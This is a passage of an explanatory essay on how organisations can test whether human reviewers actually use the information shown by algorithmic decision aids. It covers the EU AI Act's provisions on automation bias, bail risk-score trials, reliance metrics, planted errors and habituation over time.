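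Different kinds of information influenced the physicians in different ways, such as helping them resolve contradictions, consider alternatives or settle on a plan. They valued information that told them something new and was relevant to the part of the decision they were working on. A doctor might therefore want evidence at one stage of a case and a recommendation at another, so choosing only one of them seems too simple. But the study examined how physicians reasoned, not whether patients would have done better.

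### Accuracy, speed and harm to people

None of these display comparisons measured an ethical outcome, such as how much harm the decisions caused or who suffered it. Gajos and Mamykina, Buçinca and colleagues, and Le and colleagues mainly measured accuracy, along with learning, ratings or time. Zhang and colleagues recorded which airports pilots chose, how quickly they decided and what they thought of the system. Agarwal and colleagues measured agreement with specialists. The hospital study tracked deaths but didn't compare different displays.

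In radiology, accuracy is a reasonable proxy for good decisions, because a correct diagnosis usually helps the patient. It is a worse proxy for flood warnings or bail, where two people can agree on the probability and still disagree about what to do. Miller lists six things that good decision support should do, including helping to identify how each option would affect the people involved. By Miller's own assessment, none of the five approaches in the paper does this, including the display of evidence for and against.

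Some research on courts comes closer to an ethical measure. In Green and Chen's comparison of displays, the racial difference in how people departed from a risk score was smaller when they made their own estimate before seeing it. This supports having people make their own estimate first, although the participants did not decide whether to jail anyone.

Kentucky's judges did make such decisions, and the recommendation led them to release more people without money bail, even when it gave them almost no new information about the risk. The recommendation reflected the legislature's view of how much risk to accept in return for keeping people out of jail. Showing only the evidence would have left each judge to decide how much risk to accept.

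## How can an organisation test whether its reviewers use the information?

Kentucky's legislature influenced judges by recommending what to do. The European Union's AI Act instead sets rules for how people oversee a system and warns that they may follow it too readily.

Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include the safety components of some products, as well as systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively and are able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

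These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment to the Act had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

### Can a law require awareness?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a supplier needs to do more than put a warning in the manual to satisfy Article 14. The Act requires oversight to be effective, so they think someone has to check whether the warning worked. The supplier controls the screen and the instructions but not the reviewer's workload, training or working conditions, which can also cause automation bias. They believe the organisation using the system should share the duty, although the Act mentions automation bias only in the supplier's obligations.

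Experiments suggest that awareness may not be enough. Skitka's lesson on automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other, and the hiring and banking professionals in Gaudeul's study still picked up the biases of an AI they had been warned about.

A breach would also be hard to prove. Courts already infer states of mind such as intent, but a single bad decision rarely shows automation bias, because a careful reviewer can also be wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions in which reviewers worked.

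Sometimes people also disagree about what the right decision was. Suppose the supplier of a hiring system promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the ratio is 75%. A reviewer who approves the list may have trusted the system too much, or may have judged the process fair even though the ratio is below 80%. That ratio does not settle whether the process was fair under EU discrimination law.

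Another problem is that the Act mentions only one kind of mistake, automation bias. A supplier worried about it could design its system to encourage doubt, and reviewers might then reject good advice. Demand planners already do a lot of harm this way, even when their systems don't encourage doubt.

EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives organisations a further reason to find out what their reviewers do. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision if the final decision on a loan depended decisively on it, even though a person had formal power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

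### When review excuses a bad system

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend such a system by pointing to the person who checks it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations may put off proper testing because they assume reviewers will catch any errors.

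One of its examples is Robodebt, which Australia's welfare agency used from 2016 to 2019 to reclaim supposed overpayments. Staff were responsible for checking the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many staff processed notices without proper review. In Poland, employment advisers had the authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

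### Why approval rates and surveys mislead

An organisation's first idea is often to count how often reviewers agree with the system. The EDPS describes an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That sounds like rubber-stamping, but it depends on what the officers would have decided alone. Here are two imaginary police forces with the same rate:

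| Out of 100 cases | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Officer would have agreed anyway | 90 | 60 |
| Officer disagreed at first, then followed the system | 5 | 35 |
| Officer disagreed and overrode the system | 5 | 5 |
| Share of disagreements in which the officer gave way | 50% | 88% |

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes the measure of reliance in the last row. It separates the two forces, but it doesn't show whether the officers were right to defer to the system. If the system is much better than they are, Force B may protect more people.

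Satisfaction surveys are also a poor test of whether reviewers use the information. People in Bansal's experiment liked the expert-written arguments but didn't become more accurate, and Green and Chen's participants didn't seem to notice that a risk score had changed their priorities.

### Showing the information in half of cases

A better test is to show the information in a randomly chosen half of cases, hide it in the rest and compare how many mistakes reviewers make. But a decision can prevent anyone from finding out whether it was a mistake. If a judge releases someone without bail, the court eventually learns whether that person commits a new crime, but if the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done without it. The court therefore can't count how many people it needlessly asked for bail.

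It can still measure how the information changed that number. Ben-Michael and colleagues proved this for the method they used to test the risk printout in Dane County. Suppose a larger court runs the same experiment, with these results:

| Per 1,000 people | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 560 | 600 |
| Released, new crime | 190 | 210 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 190 |

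Call the number of people who would commit no new crime if released G. Nobody knows G, but because the court assigned cases at random, it should be the same in both groups apart from chance. Each of these people either went free, which was correct, or had to post bail needlessly:

G = correct releases + needless bail

Needless bail is therefore G − 560 without the printout and G − 600 with it, a fall of 40 whatever G is. For example, it fell from 140 to 100 if G is 700, and from 190 to 150 if G is 750. In general, the change in needless bail equals the change in correct releases with the sign reversed.

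The court can directly count the other kind of error, releases followed by a new crime. These rose by 20, but total errors fell by 20, so cases of needless bail fell by 40. The printout therefore helped if the court considers needless bail more than half as bad as a release that ends in a new crime.

The result still doesn't show that the judge learned to identify who was safe to release. The judge released 60 more people, and correct releases rose by 40. If G is 700, picking 60 people at random from those who would otherwise have had to post bail would have added about 34 correct releases, so the judge chose better than chance. If G is 750, random picks would have added about 46, so the judge chose worse than chance. The experiment can't show which is true, so the printout may have helped the judge see who was safe to release, or may just have made the judge more lenient.

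### What the experiment needs

The argument depends on the printout affecting a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. It would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and this changed how some of them behaved. The printout in one case must also not affect decisions in other cases. To make this more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests.

They also acknowledge that the method looks only at what a person would do if released without bail. It counts bail as correct for anyone who would then commit a crime, including someone who would pay the bail and commit the crime anyway.

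The experiment also needs many cases. With 1,000 people in each group, chance could easily move the total in the example by 70 errors per 1,000 in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 20, the court would need about 25,000 people in each group, although adjusting for age and criminal record could reduce that number. A small trial may show no significant change even if there was a worthwhile one.

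Comparing the judge with the tool acting alone is harder, because the tool never decided any cases. When the tool recommended bail and the judge released the person, researchers can see how the person behaved and mark both decisions. But they can't see how someone would have behaved without bail if the judge demanded it against the tool's recommendation. If there are 80 such people per 1,000, the tool might have made anything from 80 fewer errors than the judge to 80 more in their cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated a range instead of a single figure. The range was narrower because the Dane County tool was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed, so the judge had released most of the people in dispute.

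### What would an ideal reviewer do?

A trial shows whether reviewers improved, but not how much better they could have done with the information they had. Guo and colleagues measure this by comparing reviewers with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it perfectly.

Suppose a reviewer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and writes down an answer each time before seeing the system's. The two answers agree in 60 cases and are right in 54 of those. In the other 40, exactly one of the two answers is right. The screen shows high confidence for 20 of these, and the system is right in 18 of them. It shows low confidence for the other 20, and the system is right in only 6.

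The reviewer follows the system in 15 cases of each kind, so the confidence rating doesn't affect what they do. The table compares this reviewer's average results with those of several alternatives.

| Approach | Follows the system at high confidence | Follows the system at low confidence | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep own answer | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 70 |
| Always follow the system | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 78 |
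| The actual reviewer | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 76 |
| Follow it as often, but in the best cases | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 82 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 86 |

The ideal decision-maker gets eight more answers right than someone who always follows the system, which is the most that combining a person with the system can add here. The actual reviewer gets ten fewer right than the ideal. Four of those ten are lost because the reviewer follows the system 30 times instead of 20, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other six are lost because the reviewer follows it in the wrong cases. They call this discrimination loss, a failure to tell good advice from bad.

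An organisation that looked only at how often the reviewer followed the system might tell them to trust it less. If the reviewer then followed it in ten cases of each kind, they would match the ideal rate but get only 74 answers right, two fewer than before. The reviewer instead needs to learn to use the confidence rating.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed Bansal's experiment with law school questions. Following the AI on the wrong questions lowered people's performance much more than following it too often. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this had little effect on their performance.

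The reanalysis may exaggerate that loss. Each question had its own text, so the calculation could treat the ideal decision-maker as knowing which answer was right, with hindsight no real person could have. Guo and colleagues also ran a version that grouped similar cases to avoid this problem, and it supported the same conclusions.

The method can also show that a trial is unlikely to find any benefit. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from having both opinions. An organisation in that position may not need a reviewer for accuracy, though it could still want one for other reasons.

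To use this method, an organisation has to record what reviewers think before they see the system's output. Asking for this first answer can change how reviewers behave, as the think-first experiments found. The organisation can check for this by asking for a first answer in only a sample of cases and comparing the final decisions with those in the rest.

A related method identifies which information reviewers have missed. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, applied it to an experiment on spotting faked videos. They calculated how much an ideal decision-maker who knew only people's answers would gain from also knowing a particular feature of the video. Knowing whether a face flickered offered the largest gain, which means people had made poor use of that feature. The AI used it much better, but people who were shown the AI's predictions still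 used it less well than the AI did. A flood service could check its past decisions the same way to see whether officers had overlooked readings from a particular gauge.

### Did reviewers know what they were supposed to do?

Before blaming reviewers for bad decisions, an organisation should check that it gave them enough information to make good ones. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, to work out the best decision in principle.

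One of their examples is an imaginary experiment on booking flights. An AI predicts delays, and participants know that it is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed. Suppose it is equally accurate for delayed and punctual flights. If half of all flights are delayed, a flight that it flags has an 80% chance of delay. If only one in ten is delayed, the chance is 31%, because false alarms from the many punctual flights outnumber correct warnings. Participants who guess different delay rates will sensibly make different bookings, and a researcher could mistake some of these for overreliance.

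This objection weakens many claims that people rely on AI "too much". The radiologists in Dratsch's study, for example, had no reason to expect so many wrong suggestions after a run of correct ones. The objection is weaker against randomised comparisons between displays, such as the finding that showing a probability improved decisions about salting roads. If participants in both groups guess at the same missing facts, the guesses add noise but don't favour either display.

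Some researchers defend leaving facts out of experiments because people lack them in real life too. In a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman replies that people in an experiment have different goals and beliefs from people at work, so their guesses are not a good substitute for real uncertainty. At work, missing facts are a fault the organisation can fix by telling flood officers how it weighs a missed flood against a false alarm and how often the river floods. It should also judge officers by that weighting. If it tells them that a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm and then grades them on their share of correct calls, it will mark down those who followed its instructions.

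A well-informed officer can still misread the display or choose the wrong action. Hullman and colleagues add that an officer can start with a mistaken idea of how often floods happen, or change their mind too little after reading the forecast. Asking officers for a probability as well as a decision would help to show which of these errors they are making.

### Planted errors and altered details

A good system rarely makes mistakes, so reviewers may stop looking for them, and an organisation may not discover this for years. To deal with this problem, some airports use software called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS suggests using such techniques to keep reviewers of automated decisions alert.

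An organisation could do the same with old cases whose outcomes it knows, by showing reviewers a wrong forecast or recommendation. It would have to remove these cases before anyone acted on them. It should also plant cases in which the system is right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The wrong cases need to resemble the system's real mistakes, since a reviewer who catches an absurd forecast may still miss a plausible one based on a broken gauge.

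Small numbers are also a problem here. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. That is too wide to rank individual staff, though a whole department's results might be informative. Frequent planted errors can also make reviewers more careful than usual, so the catch rate may overstate the share of errors they would catch when real errors are rare.

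A variation tests whether people use a particular piece of information. The flood service could give officers two practice cases that are identical except for the loss a flood would cause. Both show a 20% chance of flooding and an evacuation cost of 1 million. In one, the loss would be 8 million, so the town should evacuate. In the other, it would be 1.5 million, so evacuation is worthwhile only if the chance of flooding is above 67%, and the town should stay. Officers who evacuate in both cases are being cautious, but they have not used the loss figure, and neither have officers who stay in both.

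The same approach works for information about who would suffer. The service could change only the number of uninsured households. It would first have to decide how much that number should matter, because otherwise it could not tell which officers had responded correctly.

### Records of what reviewers open

Software can record which panels a reviewer opens and how long each decision takes. A reviewer who approves a 40-page case file in six seconds has not read it. The AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the time stamps for signs of inattention.

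The records are much stronger evidence that people didn't use information than that they did. A reviewer may open a panel and ignore it, or leave it open while doing something else, especially if managers have set a minimum reading time. People who open a panel about harm may also have been more generous to begin with, as in the experiments on wilful ignorance.

Records are most useful alongside a randomised trial. Suppose a panel improves accuracy by ten percentage points among people who read it, but only one in ten does. The average improvement is one point, which is too small for most trials to detect, so the organisation might conclude that the information was worthless. Records showing that few people read the panel would give it a reason to try putting the information on the main screen.

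### How reviewers change over time

A test in the first month may not predict what happens in the second year. The hospital radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study rejected far fewer of the AI's findings over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

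They recommend measuring four separate effects. Suppose an organisation has four groups of reviewers and compares their accuracy after six months:

| Reviewers | Accuracy in month six |
|---|---|
| Have never had the system | 70% |
| Get it for the first time this month | 76% |
| Have had it all along | 68% |
| Had it until this month, now work without it | 66% |

The system's immediate effect is +6 points (76 minus 70). Habituation, the effect of having used it for months, is −8 points (68 minus 76), perhaps because reviewers have grown tired of its alerts and ignore them. The overall effect is therefore −2 points. The last group is 4 points less accurate than people who never had the system, which suggests its members have lost some of their skill. Wang and Baiocchi call this a skilling effect, which can also be positive if people learn from the system.

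Showing the system in a random half of each reviewer's cases could give the wrong answer here, because reviewers would get only half the usual exposure. If habituation grows in proportion to exposure, it would subtract 4 points instead of 8, and the trial would show a gain of 2 points. The organisation would then introduce the system everywhere and lose 2 points.

The Dane County trial used this case-by-case design with a single judge. Imai and colleagues tested whether the printout in one case affected later decisions and found no evidence that it did, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect. If the judge had gradually adopted the tool's approach after seeing printouts, decisions made without one would no longer show how the judge would have decided if the tool had never been introduced.

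Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising reviewers instead of cases. Some reviewers always have the system, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. Those who switch provide the two middle comparisons and the test for lost skill. Reviewers who share an office may influence one another, so the organisation may need to assign whole offices to each schedule.

The main drawback is that this design needs many reviewers. In simulations where reviewers gradually came to agree with the system more, it needed at least about 175 reviewers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when past exposure had a strong influence, and more than 3,600 when the influence was weak. The method also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the trial and recommends a single action, so it does not directly cover a chatbot that adapts to each user.

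A flood desk with a dozen officers could not run such a trial, but it could give them the same kind of practice cases before they get the panel, after a year of using it, and then with the panel hidden. New training or an unusually wet winter might also change their scores, but a sharp fall with the panel hidden would be a good reason to schedule regular practice without it.
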